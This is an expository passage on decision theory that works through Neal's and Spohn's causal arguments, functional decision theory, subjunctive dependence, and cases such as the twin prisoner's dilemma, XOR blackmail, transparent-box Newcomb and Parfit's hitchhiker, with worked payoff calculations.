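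### Three simulations and a little randomness

In the cases so far, one simulation's choice determined whether the box was filled. Neal's case uses a majority vote of three simulations, so a single choice may change nothing, and the best policy is to take both boxes very occasionally. A causal agent can arrive at this policy without knowing whether they are the real agent or one of the three simulations.

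Suppose that the real participant and the three simulations each take one box with probability p, independently of each other. The probability that at least two of the simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant receives on average 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). This is highest where its rate of change is zero:

6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000 = 0

The solution that gives the maximum is p ≈ 0.99983.

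Now take the position of one of the four. There is a ¼ chance of being real, in which case taking one box loses $1,000. There is a ¾ chance of being a simulation, but then the choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The gain from taking one box is therefore

−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

Setting this to zero gives p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, the same equation as before. At p ≈ 0.99983 the agent has no reason to prefer either option, and so no reason to regret the one the random device selects. Neal points out that this solution is stable. If everyone took one box slightly more often, the simulations would disagree less, and the agent would have reason to take both boxes slightly more often.

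The randomised policy beats always taking one box only because one of the four can take both boxes while the others take one. This is why Neal won't treat them as a single chooser. But all four still share the same p, so his example allows a weaker version of the idea, in which we could regard them as choosing one policy together and carrying it out separately.

In this example, the causal agent also has a bad stable policy, which is to take both boxes. If p is zero, the other two simulations never disagree, so no single simulation can change the forecast. The formula then gives −$250, so the agent takes both boxes. If all four agents expect the others to take both boxes, each will do the same, correctly believing that switching alone wouldn't help, and the real one will leave with $1,000. By the theorem about thirding, the best policy is among those a causal agent could settle on, but the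 agent may settle on a worse one. This difficulty doesn't arise with one simulation, because its choice always decides what goes in the box.

### Spohn's earlier decision

Wolfgang Spohn argues for one-boxing on causal grounds without assuming that the predictor simulates the agent. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976 and used to accept the usual answer that the predictor simply rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) says that this answer had come to sound self-pitying.

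He begins with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight tonight that you intend to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. You get the money whether or not you then drink it. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you can't form the intention.

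Spohn thinks this conclusion assumes that you will not really decide until noon. The scientist asked you to decide before midnight, and a real decision includes a resolve not to reopen the question. Such a decision causes the scanner to register the intention and also causes you to drink the next day. Since $10,000 is worth more to you than a few hours of illness, you should decide to drink, and then do so at noon without reconsidering.

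His diagrams treat the decision as separate from the act, with its own causes and effects. For Newcomb's problem, he draws arrows from the decision to both the forecast and the taking of the boxes. If each decision leads to the matching forecast 99% of the time, deciding on one box is worth $990,000 and deciding on both is worth $11,000. The evidential theorist gets the same figures, but here they measure what the decision causes.

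Eells's tickle defence relied on a similar diagram, in which an earlier factor influences both the forecast and the decision. Spohn makes the decision itself the common cause. Like other causal theorists, he would smoke in the smoking lesion case. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, it would be rational not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

Cooper and colleagues point out that Spohn's agent influences both the forecast and the real act, whereas the agent in the simulation argument can influence only one of them, because they are either the simulation or the real agent. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn with a different causal model, which adds knowledge of non-causal connections to the diagram and also leads to one-boxing.

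Spohn admits that his diagram fits the toxin puzzle better than Newcomb's problem. The scientist tells you about the toxin before the scan, but a participant in Newcomb's problem may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that a rational person was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He says that we have many beliefs we have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and that we may have decisions of the same sort. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

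Neal objects to this point. People can reconsider a long-held view and reach a quite different conclusion, and his conditions give the agent time and paper to do so after the predictor has filled the boxes. If the agent could still change their mind in that room, the predictor had detected only an inclination, not a decision. Spohn could answer that a truly committed agent wouldn't reopen the question, but that describes someone who has already made up their mind. It doesn't help a participant who starts thinking about the boxes for the first time and finds good arguments on both sides.

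## Functional decision theory and how it computes a choice

Neal and Spohn both look for a way in which the agent causes the forecast, either by being the simulation or by having decided beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent doesn't need to cause it. They hold that an agent, by deliberating, settles the output of its decision function, and that this output matters wherever anything computes the function, including inside the predictor. Functional decision theory (FDT) compares the function's possible outputs and recommends the one with the best results.

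An evidential agent picks the act that would be the best news, and a causal agent picks the act that would cause the best outcome. An FDT agent picks the output of its own decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome. In the program world(), a causal agent varies only the output of the second call to A(), while an FDT agent varies the output of both calls.

### Subjunctive dependence

Exact simulation is the easy case because the same code runs twice. To cover other predictors, Yudkowsky and Soares need a more general account of how a forecast can depend on a later choice.

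The argument begins with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design and have no contact with each other, but if both work properly, both display 7336. Anyone who reads the answer off one can be almost sure what the other displays, though not certain, since a cosmic ray might have disturbed one of the circuits.

Two calculators working out the same sum display the same answer because they compute the same function, not because one display causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. The name comes from the grammatical mood of "if it were", because if the sum were different, both calculators would display a different answer. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is one calculator and the predictor's model of the agent is the other. The model may be a computer simulation, a mental picture or some notes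 on scratch paper. If the model is imperfect, the dependence is weaker but doesn't disappear.

Suppose a scribe sits beside a calculator in Paris and writes down whatever it displays. Her note depends on the display causally. It also depends on it subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. They are using the term more broadly than "computing the same function" suggests, since the scribe does no addition herself.

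An agent following FDT ignores mere correlations. Suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, one in Tokyo is pink too. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, because neither colour depends on the other or on any shared function.

A causal theorist may suspect that subjunctive dependence is just the effect of a common cause, since any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that two calculators on different sides of the universe would also give matching answers, even if one was made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. So a shared function can explain a match without a shared history. But when a predictor has examined the agent, the agent's make-up is a common cause of the forecast and the choice. A causal theorist can accept that both depend on one function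 and still deny that this should guide anyone's decision.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) defended free choice in a universe that is deterministic and essentially a computation. If a program produces an agent's choice, it is natural to ask what else depends on the program's result. Yudkowsky and Soares list the book among works with ideas like theirs, along with papers by the philosophers David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Spohn.

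Much of the later development took place on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* there on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai describes an artificial intelligence's decision algorithm, S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns a string Y. If S returns Y, then every program that calls S on X gets Y. The choice also affects programs that instead call S′, an algorithm that is written differently but always gives the same answers. Dai then treats the physical world as a program that contains S. S looks for every place where the world program calls it on X, and returns the Y that makes that program's run turn out best. A predictor that models the agent in quite different code therefore poses no special difficulty, provided that S can recognise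 the model as equivalent to itself. Dai left that task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that nobody had yet written.

Dai's algorithm does not revise its probabilities when X arrives, hence the later name, updateless decision theory. In a second version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out formally, the algorithm first chooses a whole policy. For each policy f, it computes

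EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a way the world's history might go, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm follows f, and U(E) is its utility. The algorithm finds the best policy once, and on receiving X it simply does what that policy prescribes for X. Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with causal decision theory, where the choice enters the agent's model of the world like magic, with no causes of its own.

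Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's earlier proposal. Six days after Dai's post, he summarised it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* as choosing as though one controlled the output of the computation one implements, "including the output of all other instantiations and simulations of that computation". A later paper, *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), added computations to Pearl's causal diagrams and represented the agent's decision as the output of one of them. FDT has since replaced the timeless theory, according to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, but FDT keeps this part almost unchanged.

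The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, introduced FDT in March 2017. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) called it the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. The paper it announced, *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Levinstein and Soares, was published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Schwarz, who thinks the theory is wrong, reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed the longer paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. He says the editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after an earlier round.

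### What changes in the formula

Causal decision theory and FDT can both use Pearl's interventions, written do(...), and they differ in which variable the agent sets:

- causal: U(a) = Σ P(state | do(act = a)) × u(a, state)
- functional: U(a) = Σ P(state | do(F = a)) × u(a, state)

Here a is an option, such as taking one box, and F is the output of the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares write this output as FDT(P, G, x) because the function takes as inputs the agent's probabilities P, the diagram G and the agent's observations x.

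The variable "act" stands for what the agent's body physically does, while F stands for the mathematical fact of what a certain function returns for certain inputs. The diagram must therefore include mathematical facts as well as physical ones. It might contain a node for the value of 6288 + 1048, with an arrow to the display of every calculator working out that sum. Similarly, F has arrows to the agent's act and to any forecast that tracks the agent's reasoning.

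*Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes this in the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The theory still recommends acts, as its rivals do, although the slogan could suggest that the agent picks an algorithm to follow. The agent considers the algorithm only to work out what each act is worth.

Functional decision theory is somewhat circular, because it uses a function whose input includes a diagram with a node for that function's own output. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is harmless because the agent needs a name for the output but doesn't need to know its value in advance, much as we can write x for the answer to a problem before solving it. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

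A causal agent uses an observation x to revise its probabilities, while an agent following FDT uses x to pick which node to set, because x is one of the function's inputs. The difference doesn't matter while the opaque box stays closed, but it matters a great deal when the agent can see inside.

In ordinary decisions, FDT agrees with both older theories. When the student chooses between revising and the cinema, nobody has forecast the choice, and everything connected with the choice is one of its effects. Setting F therefore has the same consequences as setting the act, and all three formulas give revising a score of 9 and the cinema a score of 5.

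### What FDT keeps and what it replaces

FDT, like evidential and causal decision theory, holds that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares write this expected utility as a sum over possible outcomes, with each outcome's utility weighted by the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent chose action a. The theories differ only in how the agent imagines choosing a. An evidential agent imagines learning that they chose it, a causal agent imagines their body doing it with the past unchanged, and an agent following FDT imagines their decision function returning it.

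Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a representation theorem supports FDT. Such a theorem states that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some set of probabilities and utilities. James Joyce's 1999 version covers both evidential and causal decision theory because it doesn't specify what the agent should believe would happen under each option. FDT specifies those beliefs in a third way, so they conclude that the theorem covers it too.

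They argue for this by analogy with causal decision theory but do not prove it. An agent using FDT has to consider what would follow if a function returned an output that it does not return. This is a counterpossible, and the theorem applies only if probabilities involving counterpossibles obey Joyce's axioms. Even if they do, the theorem gives no reason to choose one of the three theories over the others, since it would apply to all of them.

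FDT replaces the causal theorist's principle of dominance by changing what is held fixed when choices are compared. The causal theorist holds the forecast fixed while the choice changes, which makes taking both boxes better in either state. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. They propose to hold fixed the relation between forecast and choice instead, so that switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer. They admit that every theory generates its own version of dominance in this way, so neither version is an independent argument. This is one reason they prefer to compare theories by how much their followers earn.

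### Newcomb's problem node by node

For an agent following FDT, the diagram of Newcomb's problem has five nodes. F has arrows to the act and to the forecast. The forecast has an arrow to the opaque box, and the box and the act each have an arrow to the payoff. Suppose that the forecast matches F 99% of the time. The agent sets F to each possible output in turn and follows the arrows:

| Node | F is set to "one box" | F is set to "both boxes" |
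|---|---|---|
| Act | One box | Both boxes |
| Forecast | "One box" with probability 0.99 | "One box" with probability 0.01 |
| Opaque box | Full with probability 0.99 | Full with probability 0.01 |
| Expected payoff | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |

An agent using functional decision theory takes one box. Its expected values match those of evidential decision theory, although Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 in one place for the evidential value of one-boxing. A causal agent intervenes on its act rather than on the output of its decision function. Its causal graph has no arrow from the act to the prediction, so it takes both boxes.

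An obvious objection is that the agent already expects to take one box, so they are 99% sure that the box is full and might as well take the other $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent will still ask what would happen if they took both boxes, and will imagine their function returning "both boxes". In that imagined case, the forecast is different and the box is probably empty. The agent's confidence that the box is full doesn't carry over, because it depended on the function returning "one box". A causal theorist thinks this is the wrong thing to imagine, since taking both boxes won't change whether the box is full.

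This reasoning does not require the agent to believe in backward causation. The agent accepts that its choice sends no signal back to the earlier forecast, and holds only that it makes no sense to vary one output of a function while keeping another output of the same function fixed.

The calculation requires the forecast to depend on F. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a case where it doesn't. The agent has blue eyes, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. No arrow runs from the agent's decision function to their eye colour, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT recommends taking one box when the probability of a full box would be more than 0.001 higher if F were "one box" than if it were "both boxes", the same threshold that Sjölander found for his Δ.

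FDT therefore seems to agree with Neal that the agent should take one box if the predictor simulates the agent, and both if the predictor only sorts people into categories. Its answer doesn't depend on whether the agent knows their own category. In Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians, evidential decision theory recommends one box because the agent doesn't know which trait the predictor is using. But if church membership or bowling scores determine the prediction, and the agent's reasoning about the boxes neither affects those traits nor computes a function that the predictor also computes, FDT recommends taking both boxes despite that ignorance.

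### Why the agent needn't wonder who they are

Neal's argument for one-boxing works only if the simulation is conscious, cares about the real participant's money, and can't tell that it is a simulation. FDT doesn't need these assumptions. An agent can be certain that they are the real participant and that nothing in the predictor's computer was ever conscious, and still conclude that the computer's output depends on the function they are computing.

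The predictor need not contain a copy of the agent. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* shows this with a version of the story in which Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for them tomorrow. The agent can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and will survive only by being in a different city from Death. Death fixed his destination yesterday and predicts perfectly. According to the paper, he may have just looked up the agent's whereabouts in an appointment book. He knows nothing about how the agent thinks, but if the book is reliable, it reads "Damascus" because the agent's decision function returns "stay". Setting F to "stay" puts Death in Damascus, and setting it to "flee" puts him in Aleppo. The agent dies either way, so FDT recommends staying and saving the dollar.

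A causal agent who is confident of staying expects Death in Damascus and would rather flee, but once confident of fleeing, they would rather stay. Let p be their probability of staying, which is also their probability that Death will be in Damascus, and let survival be worth $1,000. Staying is worth 1,000(1 − p) and fleeing, which costs a dollar, is worth 1,000p − 1. These are equal at p = 0.5005, where the agent's deliberation ends in Joyce's version of causal decision theory. Joyce permits either act at that point, so the agent may pay the dollar to flee to Aleppo and die there.

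FDT and the self-location argument also differ in how much they favor one-boxing. When the agent thinks they are equally likely to be real or simulated, Neal's causal calculation puts one-boxing ahead by $499,500. FDT puts it ahead by $979,000 if the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent thinks about being simulated. The figures differ because a causal agent is either the simulation or the participant and counts only the effects of that one's choice, while FDT counts everything that depends on the output they share. An agent who is sure that the simulation is a zombie should take both boxes according to Neal's argument, but one box according to FDT.

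A causal theorist can accept every step of Neal's argument without changing their theory. Accepting FDT is a larger concession, because they have to let a decision depend on something that their choice does not cause.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two people can be in the same relation as the agent and the predictor's model. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and a psychological twin who sit in separate rooms and choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other reasons in exactly the same way, and each wants money only for themselves. The agent's payoffs are:

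| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is the table for Newcomb's problem with new labels, as we would expect from Lewis's comparison of the two problems. A causal agent holds the twin's choice fixed and defects. The twin reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets $1,000.

In FDT's graph, F has an arrow to each twin's act. Setting F to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate, for $1,000,000 each, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for $1,000 each. The agent therefore cooperates out of self-interest. Yudkowsky had earlier presented this as a formal version of what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality".

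Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use two copies of a computer program as the twins, so there is no doubt that they are alike. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A programmer who can alter one copy before it acts should make it defect, because the other copy will go on as before. A programmer who is writing the original, and knows that someone will copy it, should make it cooperate. A causal theorist can agree with both pieces of advice, because in each case the programmer considers only what their own work will cause. The dispute is about which of these positions the program itself is in while it deliberates. Soares and Fallenstein think it is in the second, since its copy will reach the same conclusion it does.

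The match doesn't have to be exact. They recommend cooperating with an opponent who will make the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. With their payoffs, cooperating averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and defecting averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Because an approximate match is enough, they expect such problems to arise in practice, for example between a program and programmers who know its workings well enough to predict it.

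### Smoking with the lesion

Evidential decision theory, like FDT, recommends cooperating with the twin and taking one box. Lewis, with Newcomb's problem in mind, had accused evidential theorists of an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) conclude in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that if FDT reaches the same verdict in that problem without managing any news, the verdict alone can't show what is wrong with the evidential theory.

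Unlike an accurate predictor, the lesion in the smoking lesion problem does not model how the agent decides. In the diagram for FDT, F has an arrow to smoking but none to the lesion or to cancer, so the probability of cancer is the same whether F is "smoke" or "refrain". Smoking is worth 1,000 units more, so FDT recommends it. FDT thus recommends both smoking and taking one box under a single rule, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought inconsistent.

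A lesion can't change what a function returns for given inputs, so Yudkowsky and Soares link the lesion to smoking by having it change the inputs. People with the lesion value smoking at 1,000 units and people without it value smoking at −1, but neither group can tell by introspection which preferences it has. Someone whose calculation uses the value 1,000 therefore doesn't know this, and believes with probability p that they have the lesion. If they do, this calculation controls their action, and returning "smoke" gains 1,000 units. If they don't, a different calculation controls their action, and the output of this one changes nothing. The expected gain from returning "smoke" is 1,000p, which is positive for any p above zero.

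Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it is odd for an agent not to know whether they like smoking. They add that if everyone followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke and the correlation between smoking and cancer would not exist. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

A cleaner example appears in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. Among people who chew gum, 90% die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of those who don't. Then a second study finds a gene that leads people to chew gum and also makes them prone to abscesses:

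| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum protects people with the gene and people without it, so an agent should chew in either case, even though a friend would be dismayed to hear of the decision. Using gum in the example instead of cigarettes keeps readers' knowledge about smoking from influencing their answer, since few already believe that gum is deadly.

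Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that Newcomb's problem differs from the lesion problem by the causal theorist's own standards. A causal agent who could bind themselves before the predictor examined them would gladly commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. They would see no point in committing to avoid gum, because no commitment changes a gene. The argument does show that the two problems differ in more than their labels. But the causal agent values the commitment to take one box because it would affect a forecast the predictor has yet to make. It takes a further argument to show that someone who made no commitment should act as if they had.

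### XOR blackmail

The tickle defence lets evidential theorists recommend smoking, so opponents wanted a case where it doesn't apply. Soares and Fallenstein devised one that later papers call XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested their house, which would cost $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs or lies finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The letter explains all this and asks for the money. There are four cases:

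| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | Letter arrives; agent loses $1,000 | No letter; agent loses $1,000,000 |
| Agent would refuse | No letter; agent loses nothing | Letter arrives; agent loses $1,000,000 |

An evidential agent who has received the letter considers only the two cases in which it arrives. If they pay, there are certainly no termites and they lose $1,000. If they refuse, there certainly are termites and they lose $1,000,000. So they pay, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

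Self-knowledge doesn't help this agent as it helped the smoker with a craving, because no inner cause links the agent's character to the termites. They are linked because the predictor sends the letter in only two of the four cases, and even an agent with perfect self-knowledge still sees paying as good news. Jeffrey's ratifiability test doesn't help either, since an agent who has decided to pay still prefers paying.

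FDT recommends refusing. Arrows lead from F to the act and, through the forecast, to the letter, but not to the termites. Let t be the probability of termites. If F is "pay", the agent loses 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average, and if F is "refuse", the agent loses 1,000,000t. Paying changes when the letter comes and costs $1,000 each time it arrives. *Cheating Death in Damascus* reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different sum, which counts a $1,000 loss for the paying agent even when there are termites, although no letter would arrive then.

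An evidential theorist can correctly point out that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. This difference arises because the predictor sends the letter to payers only if their houses are sound, and to refusers only if theirs are infested. Among everyone the predictor considers, payers have termites as often as refusers do. The comparison between Neal's two towns is misleading in the same way, since the richer group there also has more money because of where its members already were.

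In the original version, Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial trader that faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can read the trader's code demands $100 million on the same terms. A trader that refuses loses an average of $0.6 million, all of it to scandals. A trader that pays loses the same amount to scandals and hands over $100 million in the other 99.6% of cases, for an average loss of $100.2 million.

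Causal decision theory also recommends refusing, because paying can't remove termites, but a causal agent and an agent following FDT would explain the refusal differently. If a causal agent with termites were asked what would have happened if they had paid, they would say that the letter and the termites would still have come and they would have lost another $1,000. In that imagined case, the predictor who never errs has made a mistake. An agent following FDT would say that if they were disposed to pay, the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter, even though they are holding the letter as they say this.

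## Choosing after seeing that the box is full

An agent following FDT refuses to pay the XOR blackmailer because it considers cases in which the letter it received never came. The same reasoning gives a stranger result in a version of Newcomb's problem that Drescher described in 2006, in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000, and the agent can see whether the large one holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, put the $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full.

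If the agent sees that both boxes are full before choosing, evidential decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice is no longer evidence about the contents. The probability that the million is there is 1 whatever the agent does, so taking only the million is worth $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000. Causal decision theory gives the same figures and the same advice. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is also the most common view of the case, but functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking only the million.

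### What the agent does with the observation

An agent following FDT uses what it observes to pick which output to set, so two outputs matter here. F(full) is its response to a full box, and F(empty) is its response to an empty one. The forecast depends on F(full) and determines whether the agent sees a full or an empty box. The agent then acts on the output that matches what it sees.

On seeing the million, the agent sets F(full) and leaves the probabilities as they were before anyone looked. Suppose that the agent would take both boxes if the large one were empty:

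| | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(full) is "one box" | Box is full; agent gets $1,000,000 | Box is empty; agent gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| F(full) is "both boxes" | Box is empty; agent gets $1,000 | Box is full; agent gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the second total, but the terms they give add up to $11,000. One-boxing is worth $10 more than in the ordinary problem, because the agent can now see when the box is empty and take the $1,000.

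The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this accurate. If it is right with probability R, leaving the $1,000 is worth 999,000R + 1,000 and taking it is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R. Leaving it is worth more when R is above about 0.50025. Under FDT, an agent who can see the million dollars should therefore leave the $1,000 even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

The table compares policies, which are rules that specify an act for each observation the agent might make. There are four here. Leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box loses the money without affecting the forecast, so it lowers the two totals to $990,000 and $10,010. The best policy is to take one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy and then carries out the part that fits the observation. They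 say this makes no difference in the problems they discuss, though it can when several agents are involved.

In 99 cases out of 100, an agent whose F(full) is "both boxes" never sees a full box. F(full) then affects the payoff only through the forecast. Schwarz points out that in such cases FDT evaluates an act by considering situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. That can't be an answer to the question "What would happen if I did this?", since it is trivially true that if the agent did it, they would do it. He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop that question and ask only what would be true if the function had a certain output.

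An agent that does not update can still act on what it sees. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objected with the example of someone who used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. He argued that if they maximise expected utility by their earlier probabilities, they will order the avocado. Abram Demski, who defends this family of theories, replied in a comment on the critique that the earlier probabilities favour a policy of ordering whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Updating leads to the same order. The two methods lead to different choices only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens elsewhere, as the response to a full box affects the forecast.

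### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both full boxes say that an agent should give up $1,000 in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift into the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal after they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, the agent must decide whether to pay.

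A causal agent refuses to pay because they see nothing further to gain. An evidential agent also refuses, because they already know they are safe and paying would be evidence only that they are $1,000 poorer. If they foresee this in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. FDT recommends paying, for the same reason it recommends leaving the $1,000 beside the full box.

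Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent, and the payoffs bear this out. If we subtract $1,001,000 from every payoff in the transparent problem, we get the hitchhiker's:

| Transparent boxes | Payoff | Hitchhiker | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full box, leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Rescued, pays | −$1,000 |
| Full box, takes the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | Rescued, doesn't pay | $0 |
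| Empty box, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 | Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 |

If the driver is right 99% of the time, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for a policy of refusing.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the two cases differently because of how the stories are told. The vivid detail is the money left behind in the box problem and death in the desert in the hitchhiker problem. A hitchhiker who refuses to pay also betrays someone who saved their life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't rely much on intuitions that change with the wording.

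But betrayal can also change which choice has the better outcome. On all three theories, a person who would feel worse about breaking a promise than about losing $1,000 should pay. The puzzle concerns an agent who cares only about survival and money, and readers may find it hard to keep that in mind while they picture the driver. If so, the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay supports FDT less than it first appears to.

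### The argument from precommitment

Before the predictor examines them, causal and evidential agents would both choose to bind themselves to leave the $1,000. With the figures above, this commitment is worth up to $979,010. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. An agent who has to bind themselves must foresee the problem and may have to pay for a way to do it. An agent following FDT doesn't need to foresee the problem or pay, because they do what they would have bound themselves to do.

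They add that we would expect a correct theory of choice to imply that agents should follow it. Causal decision theory implies that an agent should stop following it in future problems of this kind but keep following it in any that have already begun. Simon Burgess and James Joyce, both causal theorists, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

MacAskill gives a reason for accepting it. A causal theorist can assess what sort of person to be as well as what to do, and may say that it is rational to be someone who keeps such bargains even though keeping this one is irrational. This position is coherent, but it implies that a hitchhiker who has cultivated the right disposition makes a mistake by acting on it.

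The causal theorist mainly objects to the step from binding to acting as if bound, because only the binding causes the predictor to fill the box. The argument mainly persuades people who already think that the choice and the forecast should vary together.

### The argument from the value of information

Economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make them worse off, because someone who learns a fact can always act as they would have without it. The statistician I. J. Good offered a proof of the claim in 1967, though Schwarz discusses counterexamples.

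In the transparent problem, an evidential agent would pay to avoid seeing what is in the boxes. Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, with or without a blindfold. With the blindfold, the agent faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. Without it, they know they will take both boxes whatever they see, so they expect the predictor to have left the large box empty, and their expected payoff is $11,000. They would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Similarly, an evidential agent refuses a free test that would reveal the gene behind their choice.

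An agent who chooses a policy doesn't need a blindfold, because one policy it can choose is to leave the $1,000 whatever it sees. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a side effect of always acting as one would have precommitted to act. They find it alarming that evidential agents can expect to suffer from learning more about the world.

This argument counts against only one of FDT's rivals. A causal agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so looking does them no harm and they wouldn't pay to avoid it. The argument also depends on what the predictor forecasts. In the problem as stated, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes, and putting on a blindfold afterwards doesn't change what the agent would do in that case.

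### A threat that has already arrived

When the large box is full, the agent who follows FDT gives up $1,000 but still leaves with $1,000,000. The agent can fare worse in other problems, such as one devised by Soares and Fallenstein. In it, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program herself once it is running. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

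The agent learns that the program is running. Causal and evidential decision theory recommend paying, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer leaves an agent alone if its function returns "refuse".

Now let the blackmailer make mistakes. If she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = $900 on average, while an agent who pays always gets the threat and always loses $1,000. FDT still says to refuse, and it says so to an agent who has the threat in hand and can infer that the blackmailer has made her rare mistake. That agent loses a million dollars to save a thousand. Once the error rate passes 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, but refusing would then cost only $110. They presumably meant 0.11%.)

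They openly accept this consequence, saying that the agent should take the act with the best hypothetical result even if that means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations".

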